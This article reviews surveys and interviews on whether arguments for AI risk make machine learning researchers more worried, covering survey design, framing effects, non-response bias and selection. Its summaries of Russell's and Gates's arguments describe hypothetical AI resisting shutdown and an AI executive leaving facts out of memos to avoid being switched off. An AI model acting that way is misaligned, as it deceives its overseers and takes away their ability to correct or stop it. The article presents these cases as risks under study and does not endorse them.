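# Does exposure to AI risk arguments make machine learning researchers more worried?

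## The question, and how researchers' worry is measured

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. It underlies nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Machine learning researchers disagree about whether more capable systems could one day cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some think this is a serious possibility, others think it is far-fetched, and many have never thought much about it. Researchers who know the arguments for AI risk tend to be more worried than those who do not.

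That pattern could arise because the arguments persuade people, or because people who already lean towards worry seek them out. If the arguments persuade, opinion in the field should shift as more researchers come across them. Otherwise, the worry among researchers who know the arguments mostly reflects who chose to read them. Neither explanation would settle whether the arguments are sound, since people are often persuaded by bad arguments.

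Here, *exposure* means having encountered the arguments for AI risk through reading, conversation or teaching. *Concern* means how worried a person says they are, measured by the probability they give to catastrophe or by how much they agree with a statement.

### Russell's two arguments

Survey respondents have most often seen the version of the arguments that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote for the website Edge in 2014. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, showed the passage to machine learning researchers in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and used it again in 2022 and 2023.

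Russell's worry is about a machine that is very good at making decisions, and he sets aside the question of whether it is conscious. A good decision here is one with high expected utility. To find an action's expected utility, the machine scores each possible outcome with a utility function (a numerical statement of its goals), multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. This procedure doesn't check whether the goals are sensible.

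Russell then makes two points. The first is the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of making a capable AI system pursue what its designers want. Human values are hard to specify, so the utility function, the score the machine tries to maximise, will probably leave something out. Russell gives a mathematical reason why a small omission can do great harm. Suppose the world has n variables and the score depends on only k of them. If pushing one of the other n − k variables to an extreme improves the score even slightly, a strong optimiser will do it. For example, a program that plans delivery routes might be scored only on time and fuel. Drivers' rest and pedestrians' safety don't affect the score, so the program will sacrifice any amount of either to save a few seconds. Russell compares this to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

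The other point is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek survival and resources. A machine cannot finish any task once it is switched off, and most tasks go better with more computing power and materials. A machine with a task and enough understanding to see what would get in the way could therefore resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct.

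The case for catastrophe combines the two points. The alignment problem explains why a machine might have the wrong goal, and instrumental convergence explains why people might then find it hard to correct. But a researcher can easily accept one point and doubt the other.

### What could explain the gap

*Persuasion* is a change in a person's concern that exposure causes. *Selection into exposure* is what happens when people already inclined to worry seek out the arguments, so that the exposed are more worried even if nobody has changed their mind. A little notation shows why a simple comparison cannot tell them apart. For any researcher, let C₁ be the concern they would report after meeting the arguments and C₀ the concern they would report without having met them. Then the gap between the two groups splits exactly into two parts:

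average concern of the exposed − average concern of the unexposed = (average of C₁ − C₀ among the exposed) + (average C₀ among the exposed − average C₀ among the unexposed)

The first bracket is persuasion, and the second is the gap that would exist if nobody had ever heard the arguments. A survey at one date measures only the left-hand side, because each researcher has either heard the arguments or not, and nobody can observe both C₁ and C₀ for the same person at once.

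Selection can produce a correlation between exposure and worry, but so can a shared cause. The most plausible one is short *timelines*, meaning an early estimate of when human-level or better AI will arrive. A researcher who expects such AI in ten years has a reason both to worry and to read about what might follow, so worry and exposure can rise together without either causing the other.

News events can also affect how worried everyone is, whatever they have read. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk followed in 2023. Such events matter little when comparing two groups on the same day, but they can distort a comparison over time. A researcher who read an essay in January and feels more worried in December may be reacting to what happened in between.

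Finally, *non-response bias* arises when people with certain views answer a survey more often than others. If worried researchers are more likely to answer, the measured level of concern will be too high. Non-response can also distort the gap in worry between researchers who have been exposed to the arguments and those who haven't. For example, if researchers who know the arguments but dismiss them also tend to ignore surveys about the future of AI, the exposed researchers in the data will look more worried than exposed researchers are overall.

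### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Most evidence on how worried machine learning researchers are comes from AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which in 2016 contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, in 2015 and received 352 responses. The 2022 round surveyed researchers from the same two conferences (NIPS had been renamed NeurIPS) and received 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which expanded to six publication venues, offered each respondent $50, and received 2,778 responses from about 18,500 people with working addresses.

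Katja Grace, who has led every round, describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. To reduce non-response bias, the invitation describes the topic as something like the future of AI progress and does not mention risk. Most questions go to a random 5 to 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey short and lets the team give differently worded versions of a question to random groups. If two such groups answer differently, the difference must come from the wording or from chance.

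In the main question about concern, respondents are told to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers are conditional on HLMI, so someone who doubts that it will ever arrive can still assign a high probability to an extremely bad outcome.

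The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three rounds. The table lists it with the mean and the two highest ratings of Russell's argument.

| Round | Responses (rate) | "Extremely bad", median | "Extremely bad", mean | Russell's problem "very important" | "Among the most important" in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 9% | 34% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 14% | 37% | 21% |
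| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 9% | 41% | 13% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents give very high numbers. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 48% of that year's respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, while a quarter put it at zero. In 2023, 38% put it at 10% or more, and one in ten put it at 25% or more. The steady 5% is therefore the median of a very wide range of answers, and many people could change their minds in both directions without changing it.

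Researchers' answers also don't divide neatly into optimistic and pessimistic ones. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Almost two thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

It is also unclear what respondents have in mind when they give a number for "extremely bad". Grace concedes this in AI Impacts' FAQ, noting that some respondents wrote in catastrophes other than extinction and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things.

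### How researchers rate Russell's argument

Respondents read Russell's passage and then said whether it points at an important problem. About 39% chose one of the top two answers in 2016, compared with 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. The share who said it was not a real problem fell from 11% in 2016 to 4% in 2022.

Respondents generally considered the problem important but not urgent. In 2016, 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. By 2022 that share had fallen to 40%, while 27% thought it more valuable. In 2023, most respondents judged the problem harder than others in AI (36% said "harder" and 21% "much harder"), but on the whole they did not think it more valuable to work on today.

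AI Impacts did not ask anyone to rate the problem before reading about it, so these ratings cannot show how well the argument persuades. A researcher who ticks "very important" may have been persuaded by the passage or may have held that view for ten years. In 2016 the team asked about long-run outcomes before presenting Russell's passage, but did not ask again afterwards. Showing persuasion requires comparing people who read the passage with people who did not, as a later randomised experiment with Russell's text does. The rise in ratings since 2016 does not show persuasion either, since news and a changing pool of respondents could also have produced it.

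The rating also covers both of Russell's points at once. Answers to another set of questions from 2023 suggest that researchers find the Midas problem much easier to accept than instrumental convergence. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each one in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is close to the Midas problem. "Take actions to attain power", the trait nearest to instrumental convergence, was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

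### What wording does

A *framing effect* is a difference in answers caused by how someone words or sets up a question. Several appear in ESPAI, and some are very large. In 2016, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Other respondents first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then estimated when machines would be able to do all human occupations. Their median for twenty years was 0.01%, a thousand times lower, although the two events are nearly the same. Answers also depend on whether respondents estimate dates or probabilities. In 2023, the even-odds date for HLMI was 17 years away for respondents who named the year in which it would have a given probability, and 34 years away for those who gave a probability for each of several fixed dates.

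Questions about catastrophe have the same weakness. In 2022 AI Impacts asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, and the median answer was 5%. It asked a second group for the probability that the same disaster would result specifically from human inability to control advanced AI systems. Their median answer was 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one.

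AI Impacts offered two explanations in 2022. One was noise, which was reasonable then, since only about 150 people had answered each version. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a detailed, typical-sounding story more likely than a vaguer one that contains it. The 2023 round makes noise a poor explanation. With 1,321 answers to the broad version and 661 to the narrow one, the medians were again 5% and 10%. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors.

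The narrower wording contains no argument and only names a way for things to go wrong. If that is enough to raise estimates, then an argument may raise them partly by describing a vivid route to disaster, and not only through its reasoning. It would be hard to separate these two effects in a study that gives people an essay and records a higher estimate afterwards.

The most extreme framing effect came from a study of college graduates, not machine learning researchers. In that 2023 study of forecasts about existential risk, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked for estimates of the risk from AI in two ways. Some graduates first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others', a shift that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

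If researchers behaved in the same way, the 5% figure would mean very little. Grace doubts that they do. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she writes that she knows of only one case of the effect, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable. These are fair replies, but the rounding point is stronger against the idea that small numbers confuse people than against the possibility that many people have no settled number and make one up from whatever the question offers. Showing lightning odds to a random half of an ESPAI sample would directly test whether researchers respond this way.

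### The GovAI surveys

A separate 2019 survey found a lower figure, a median of 2% for "extremely bad". *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports this survey, in which 373 researchers answered a very similar question about long-run outcomes. The team, based largely at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wrote to researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and recontacted the 2016 respondents.

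The changed definition is an obvious possible explanation for the drop, though a weak check found no clear sign of it. New respondents read about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them, rather than every task, and a weaker machine may seem less dangerous. The recontacted respondents saw the old definition, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how good or bad they expected the outcome to be overall, but only 84 people came back for the second survey. The average outlook also didn't change significantly between surveys. On a scale where 1 stands for "on balance good" and 0 for neutral, it was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019. The median for one item on the form still fell by more than half. Since people tend to write round numbers, a fairly modest shift from 5s to 1s and 0s could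 produce that fall.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported the governance part of the same 2019 survey separately, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 524 researchers who took part, 68% wanted the field to give more priority to AI safety, defined broadly as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. About 59% agreed that research institutions should review work for its ethical implications before publishing it. Respondents had high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and little trust in national militaries. A majority (58%) strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons.

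In the same survey, the median researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and two-thirds wanted more safety work. A researcher can want safer systems just because today's are biased or unreliable, so support for safety research is a poor measure of concern about extinction. The researchers rated value alignment as less important than the American public did, and critical failures of AI systems as slightly more important.

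Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how well they knew AI safety. Only 3% had never heard of it, and 15% knew it very well. Those who knew it better were more likely to support review before publication. Here too, the direction of causation is unclear, because learning about the field may have changed their views, or people who already held those views may have been more drawn to it.

### Levels of concern in 2026

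AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024 and said results were coming soon, but none seem to have appeared by December 2026, so the 2023 figures are still the latest in the series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed version by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that 38 to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction.

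O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that ESPAI's approach is misleading because it treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and because asking for the probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 researchers and instead asked an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. When asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 9% thought the risks were greater.

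These results are more compatible with ESPAI than the dispute suggests. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can reasonably worry more about disinformation, which is already here. The open-ended question measures what comes to mind first, while the probability question measures how likely people think an outcome is when asked about it. This difference matters for studying persuasion because an argument might raise a researcher's stated probability without changing their main worry, and a study that recorded only the probability would count the argument as successful.

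The newest figures come from a panel of AI experts, a different population from conference authors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates that panel members gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, which it defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered first on the assumption that AI progress would be slow up to 2030, and then on the assumption that it would be rapid.

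| Median expert: chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. None of these numbers is directly comparable to ESPAI's 5%, which has no end date, is conditional on HLMI, and includes disasters that most people survive. The experts thought lesser harm was much more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, gave a 70% chance, and members of the public gave 35%.

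The difference between the two rows of the table is also relevant to the shared-cause explanation. The experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher when they assumed rapid progress, though they had heard no new argument for AI risk in between. Two researchers who have read the same things and found them equally convincing could therefore report very different levels of concern because one expects the technology to arrive sooner.

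## Comparing researchers who know the arguments with those who do not

Researchers who have read the arguments can be far more worried than those who haven't, even if the arguments have never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers would worry about AI whatever they read, and the other 800 would not. If 60% of the 200 read the arguments, because the topic interests them, and 20% of the 800 do, then 43% of those who have read the arguments are worried, compared with 11% of those who haven't.

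| | Readers | Non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 120 | 80 |
| Not worried | 160 | 640 |
| Share worried | 43% | 11% |

In the notation introduced earlier, C₁ equals C₀ for everyone, so persuasion is zero and the whole 32-point gap comes from selection.

Suppose instead that who reads the arguments is a matter of chance. Then 11% of both groups start out worried, and if reading persuades 36% of the unworried readers, 43% of readers end up worried. A survey taken afterwards would produce the same table in both cases, however many researchers it included. The selection explanation does not need extreme assumptions, because worried researchers only have to be three times as likely as unworried ones to read about a subject that most researchers never need for their work.

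### Thought and concern in the 2023 survey

The closest ESPAI comes to asking what researchers have read is a question about how much thought they have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, each of the five possible answers came with an example. "Very little" meant that the respondent couldn't remember thinking about it, "a little" that it had come up in conversation a few times, "a moderate amount" that they read something about it now and again, "a lot" that they had thought enough to hold their own views, and "a great deal" that it was a particular interest.

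Grace and colleagues compared people who gave either of the top two answers with people who gave either of the bottom two. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less.

The gap is small, and how much researchers have thought about the subject is only a rough measure of their exposure to the arguments. The only answer option that mentions reading is the middle one, which the comparison leaves out. As with the drop in the 2019 survey, a modest shift in answers from one round number to another could also produce a gap of this size. Naming loss of control in the question raised the median by about as much.

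Grace and colleagues warn against assuming that thinking about the subject caused the gap. They write that more thought presumably improves a prediction, but that people may also think a lot about the subject because they are already concerned. Researchers who are unconvinced may also think about it less. Someone who hears the argument, finds it silly and never returns to it will truthfully report having thought about it "a little", while those who found it worth pursuing end up in the group that has thought about it more.

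People whose estimates of AI risk fell sharply may have stopped thinking about it, which weakens one of Grace's replies to the worry that 5% really stands for some minuscule number. She argues in the FAQ that if comparisons with rare events such as lightning deaths lowered estimates, people who had thought longer about AI risk would have come across them and would give lower numbers, but their numbers are similar or somewhat higher.

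The same paper also contains a much larger gap, which is almost certainly a mistake. Grace and colleagues report in one table how many people in each group gave extreme outcomes more than a 10% chance, and in another the median probability that each group gave to those outcomes. The two tables don't fit together:

| | Thought less | Thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
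| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |

If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%. The two tables may draw the line between "more" and "less" in different places, but the totals are inconsistent too. The 71% would be about 790 of 1,113 people, and the 34% about 211 of 621, which makes roughly 1,000. Among all 2,704 people who answered the question, only about 1,025 gave extremely bad outcomes 10% or more. That leaves at most about 30 of the remaining 970, who had mostly given the subject a moderate amount of thought, and the true number would be smaller because the 1,025 includes everyone who answered exactly 10%. It isn't believable that only 3% of this middle group gave answers above 10% when 34% of the people who had thought less did.

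Swapping the column headings would make the "extremely good" figures consistent, but not the "extremely bad" ones. No correction seems to have appeared, and the journal version of October 2025 repeats both tables unchanged. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data, but it is about when respondents expect AI milestones. The anonymised responses are public, so anyone could recompute the table. Until someone does, the 71% and 34% figures are best ignored. Without them, there is a gap of four percentage points on the extinction questions and none in the medians for "extremely bad".

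### Familiarity with the vocabulary of AI safety

Knowing the technical terms of AI safety is a more direct sign of exposure than having thought about the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people, mostly academic researchers, how well they knew four such terms, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than humans). Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI.

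People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23 (0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one), so about 5% of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other (the square of −0.23). With 111 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05, so the true relationship could be moderate or close to zero.

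Other differences look larger. Among participants who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. However, only about 26 people (23% of participants) knew scalable oversight that well, so the 15% represents about four people. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

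Some of those 26 were probably AI safety researchers, who made up about 9% of Field's sample. Most of these researchers came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey. They almost unanimously rejected the idea of simply turning AI off, with an average of 1.29 on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers and none of the eight agreed with the idea, then four of the other 18 did, or 22%, and the gap with the less familiar participants shrinks from 26 points to 19. Safety fellows have usually chosen the career out of concern and learned the vocabulary along the way, so this is a clear case of concern leading to exposure.

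The safety researchers also differed from everyone else on questions that the arguments for AI risk don't address. They agreed much more strongly that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Their average agreement was 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Such expectations could cause both worry and familiarity with the vocabulary.

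The abstract also understates how familiar researchers are with these ideas. It gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and an unknown number had heard the term without knowing what it meant. Some researchers may also know the idea without knowing its name. Although 63% of participants had at best heard of the term, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, a claim close to instrumental convergence.

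Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlations fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if sceptics had heard the gist of the arguments, disagreed and seen no reason to learn the terminology. About one in ten of the people invited responded, and Field acknowledges that those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

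### Who declines to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 ESPAI after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions included extinction with no explanation of how it would happen.

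Refusals like Dietterich's could matter a great deal if they were common. Suppose worried researchers are k times as likely to answer as the others, and a share s of respondents is worried. The share of all researchers who are worried is then

s / (s + k(1 − s))

If 40% of respondents are worried and worried researchers are three times as likely to respond as others (k = 3), the true figure is 18%, less than half the survey figure. At the 2023 response rate of 15%, about 33% of worried researchers and only 11% of the rest would have to respond. A gap that large seems unlikely when the invitation doesn't mention risk. If k is 1.5, the true figure is 31%. That difference in response rates is more plausible, since the share of people in industry was only 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents.

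Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the bias is small. Almost everyone who started answering in 2023 finished, and only around 15% of the people who looked at the questions, or about 490, left without answering any. If they had all stayed and given extremely bad outcomes a zero chance, the share of respondents who put the chance at 5% or more would have fallen from 58% to 49%. This calculation leaves out people who guessed the subject and never opened the survey, and Grace has little evidence about them. In 2024 the team asked non-respondents for their reasons. Only 12 replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems.

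Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suggested to Scientific American that such surveys over-represent junior people, who get less email. She was right about who answers, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. But this made little difference to the results, because 59% of these well-cited respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as everyone else. Respondents with twenty or more years in their field were slightly less concerned, with 48% giving at least that chance.

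A few enthusiasts can't account for the overall median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a subject they had hardly considered. Also, only 10.3% of all respondents called it a particular interest.

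But this defence of the survey weakens the case that researchers worry because of the arguments. If people who have barely encountered the subject already say 5%, a typical researcher doesn't need the arguments to reach that figure. Those people may have absorbed the idea from films and headlines, or they may have had no view until the question mentioned extinction, and then picked a small round number. In either case, any effect of the arguments would have to appear as concern above 5%, and the only evidence of that in the survey is the gap between 5% and 9%.

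Refusals could also account for some of that gap. Dietterich clearly had views on the subject, so if he had responded, he would have been among those who had thought a lot about it. Imagine 100 researchers who know the arguments and 100 who don't, with 40 worried in each group. If half of the 60 unworried researchers who know the arguments refuse to take part, as he did, 40 of the remaining 70 are worried, or 57%. The researchers who don't know the arguments have no reason to refuse, so their figure stays at 40%. Grace's check on people who had thought little can't detect this, because the missing sceptics would all be among those who had thought a lot.

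### Changes between survey years

Grace and colleagues found no increase in researchers' concern between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, even though AI risk went from a niche subject to front-page news in that time. If hearing about AI risk makes researchers worry, their concern should have risen. Researchers also came to expect HLMI much sooner, which should have raised concern further.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
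|---|---|---|---|
| Year with even odds of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI, mean | – | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same from loss of control, mean | – | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median probability for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, and the share of people giving them at least a 10% probability fell by ten percentage points. That drop is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The wider range of conferences in 2023 doesn't explain the drop well either, since respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the full sample.

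A more likely explanation for the fall is that many people gave up partway through the 2022 survey. Only 73% of respondents finished that year, compared with 95% in 2023, and only 559 of the 738 answered the question about long-run outcomes. If the people who dropped out were mostly unconcerned, the 48% was too high. In the extreme case where none of the missing 179 would have answered 10% or more, the true figure for 2022 was 36%, and there was no fall. Answers to the two questions about extinction and disempowerment barely changed between the years, which also suggests that concern stayed about the same.

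Flat concern during a year of intense publicity is evidence against a large effect of publicity. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the arguments, because much of the coverage didn't contain any. One of the two open letters of 2023, from the Center for AI Safety, is a single sentence that calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority and gives no reasons. A modest effect of the arguments could also have gone unnoticed. Suppose 30% of researchers encountered them for the first time that year, and one in ten of these raised their estimate of the risk from below 10% to above it. The share of all researchers above 10% would rise by three percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error in surveys of this size.

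Opinion had changed more in the years before ChatGPT, when AI drew less public attention. Support for giving AI safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, but by only two in the following year. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022. Shorter timelines can't explain these changes, because the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year. The arguments about AI risk may have spread slowly through the field, or everyday problems with AI systems may have made safety research look more useful.

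It may also be that few individuals changed their minds and newcomers held different views. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their main area of AI for five years or less, so many were not yet working in it in 2016.

A panel, in which the same people answer the same questions at different dates, could distinguish newcomers from converts. The 84 people who answered both the 2016 and the 2019 surveys form a small panel. If a quarter of them had encountered the arguments between the surveys, any conclusion about persuasion would depend on 21 people. Many researchers have now taken ESPAI more than once and could form a larger panel, but Grace and colleagues report each round separately and do not track individuals across rounds.

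A large survey that followed the same researchers over time would show who was already worried before reading the arguments, and whether readers' concern later rose more than that of researchers who hadn't read them. But researchers would still choose what to read between surveys, and an impressive new AI system could lead someone to read the arguments and also make them more worried.

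## Asking researchers what changed their minds

A more direct way to look for persuasion is to explain the arguments to researchers and ask whether their views changed. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, did this with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to Gates's *Interviews*, an online archive of the project, 92 of them came from a random draw of submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and five came from outside recommendations.

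The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but, as Gates recalls, not AI safety. Usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors accepted, about a third of the response rate in the 2023 ESPAI. Gates thinks those who accepted were disproportionately friendly, sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the payment. Such people may also be more likely than most to agree with an interviewer.

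### What the researchers made of the arguments

The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented the alignment problem and instrumental convergence separately, using the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Gates explained, for the alignment problem, that human values are hard to turn into mathematics. The interviewee then responded to the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous.

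In the example for instrumental convergence, which Gates calls "instrumental incentives", the AI executive needs human approval for its big plans and must summarise each in a one-page memo. It leaves out facts that might lead people to shut it down. The argument was that highly intelligent systems will have "an incentive to behave in ways" that stop people from shutting them off or restricting how they pursue their goals, and that this too is dangerous.

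Of the 95 researchers who gave a view on the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point. For the instrumental incentives argument, it was 55 of 91. The similarity is surprising, because respondents to the 2023 ESPAI thought AI was much more likely to pursue goals in unexpected ways than to seek power. The memo story may have made the instrumental incentives argument more convincing, since it gives the machine a specific motive in a familiar setting, while ESPAI respondents saw only a short phrase about attaining power.

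The scores are also generous, because they count anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, even if that person rejected it elsewhere in the conversation. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the alignment argument, and at least 15 did the same with the instrumental incentives argument. If a single rejection counted as a no instead, support would fall from 58% to at most 39% for the alignment argument and from 60% to at most 44% for the instrumental incentives argument.

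Researchers who rejected the alignment argument often expected the problem to be solved in the normal course of AI development, or thought that testing would catch failures before release. Some said that perfect alignment isn't necessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. The most common objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that nobody would give a machine such an objective and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. In many of these replies, researchers accepted that a badly designed machine could be dangerous but denied that competent people would build one or leave it unsupervised. Another 17 researchers said they were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

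A researcher can fully agree with an argument for AI risk and still have little concern about it. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist "completely" agrees with the alignment argument, partly because they think society could never settle on what an AI should aim for. But they also think general AI is at least 50 years away, and that climate change, pandemics and nuclear war are much more likely to cause societal collapse. At the end of the interview, the neuroscientist reports no particular change of mind.

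### What changed, and in which direction

Gates's records contain answers from 58 people on whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Of these, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer. The 41% is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. Gates also started asking the question regularly only later in the study. If none of the 39 people without a recorded answer had changed their minds, the share of all 97 would be 25%.

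Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants two yes-or-no questions about the effects of the interview, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work. Only four did not reply, so non-response bias among the participants is hardly a problem here.

A bigger problem is that neither question about beliefs covered the direction of the change. A researcher could truthfully report a lasting effect after becoming less worried, or after learning that the field of AI alignment exists. One professor, who had already spent hundreds of hours thinking about advanced AI, said they mainly came away from the conversation unsure how typical their views were. Nineteen people who had told Gates they had not changed their minds answered the later email, and seven of them reported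 a lasting effect.

Lasting effects were also more common among people who had not accepted the alignment argument. About 60% of them reported one, compared with about 45% of those who had called the argument valid. Some sceptics may have been persuaded later, or they may have enjoyed an unfamiliar discussion. With only 82 people, the gap could also be due to chance.

The clearest evidence of which way researchers changed their minds comes from their timelines. Thirty researchers said at some point that AI able to replace all human jobs would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the denial came first in each. The researchers seem to have changed their minds during the conversation, towards a belief that makes the risk easier to take seriously. But four of the nine put the date more than 200 years away,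 which gives little reason for alarm.

The 12 people who reported new actions are a slightly better sign of persuasion, because almost none of them had heard of AI alignment before. If the arguments have an effect, it should be largest among people hearing them for the first time. But stated interest was a poor guide to action, since none of the 13 researchers who had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research reported doing anything new.

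Gates had no control group. A useful one would have been similar researchers who spent an hour discussing something else with an equally friendly interviewer and later answered the same questions. Some of them would also have reported lasting effects, out of politeness or because a long conversation about their work is memorable. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of the 51% came from the arguments.

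Some of the effect may have come from Gates. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates compares the interviews to therapy and says the relationship between the two people affects how open they are, separately from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates's friendliness, knowledge of the arguments and Stanford position probably all helped. The same arguments in an essay could have had a smaller effect.

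### Who accepted the arguments

Gates's team also looked for characteristics that correlated with accepting the arguments. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

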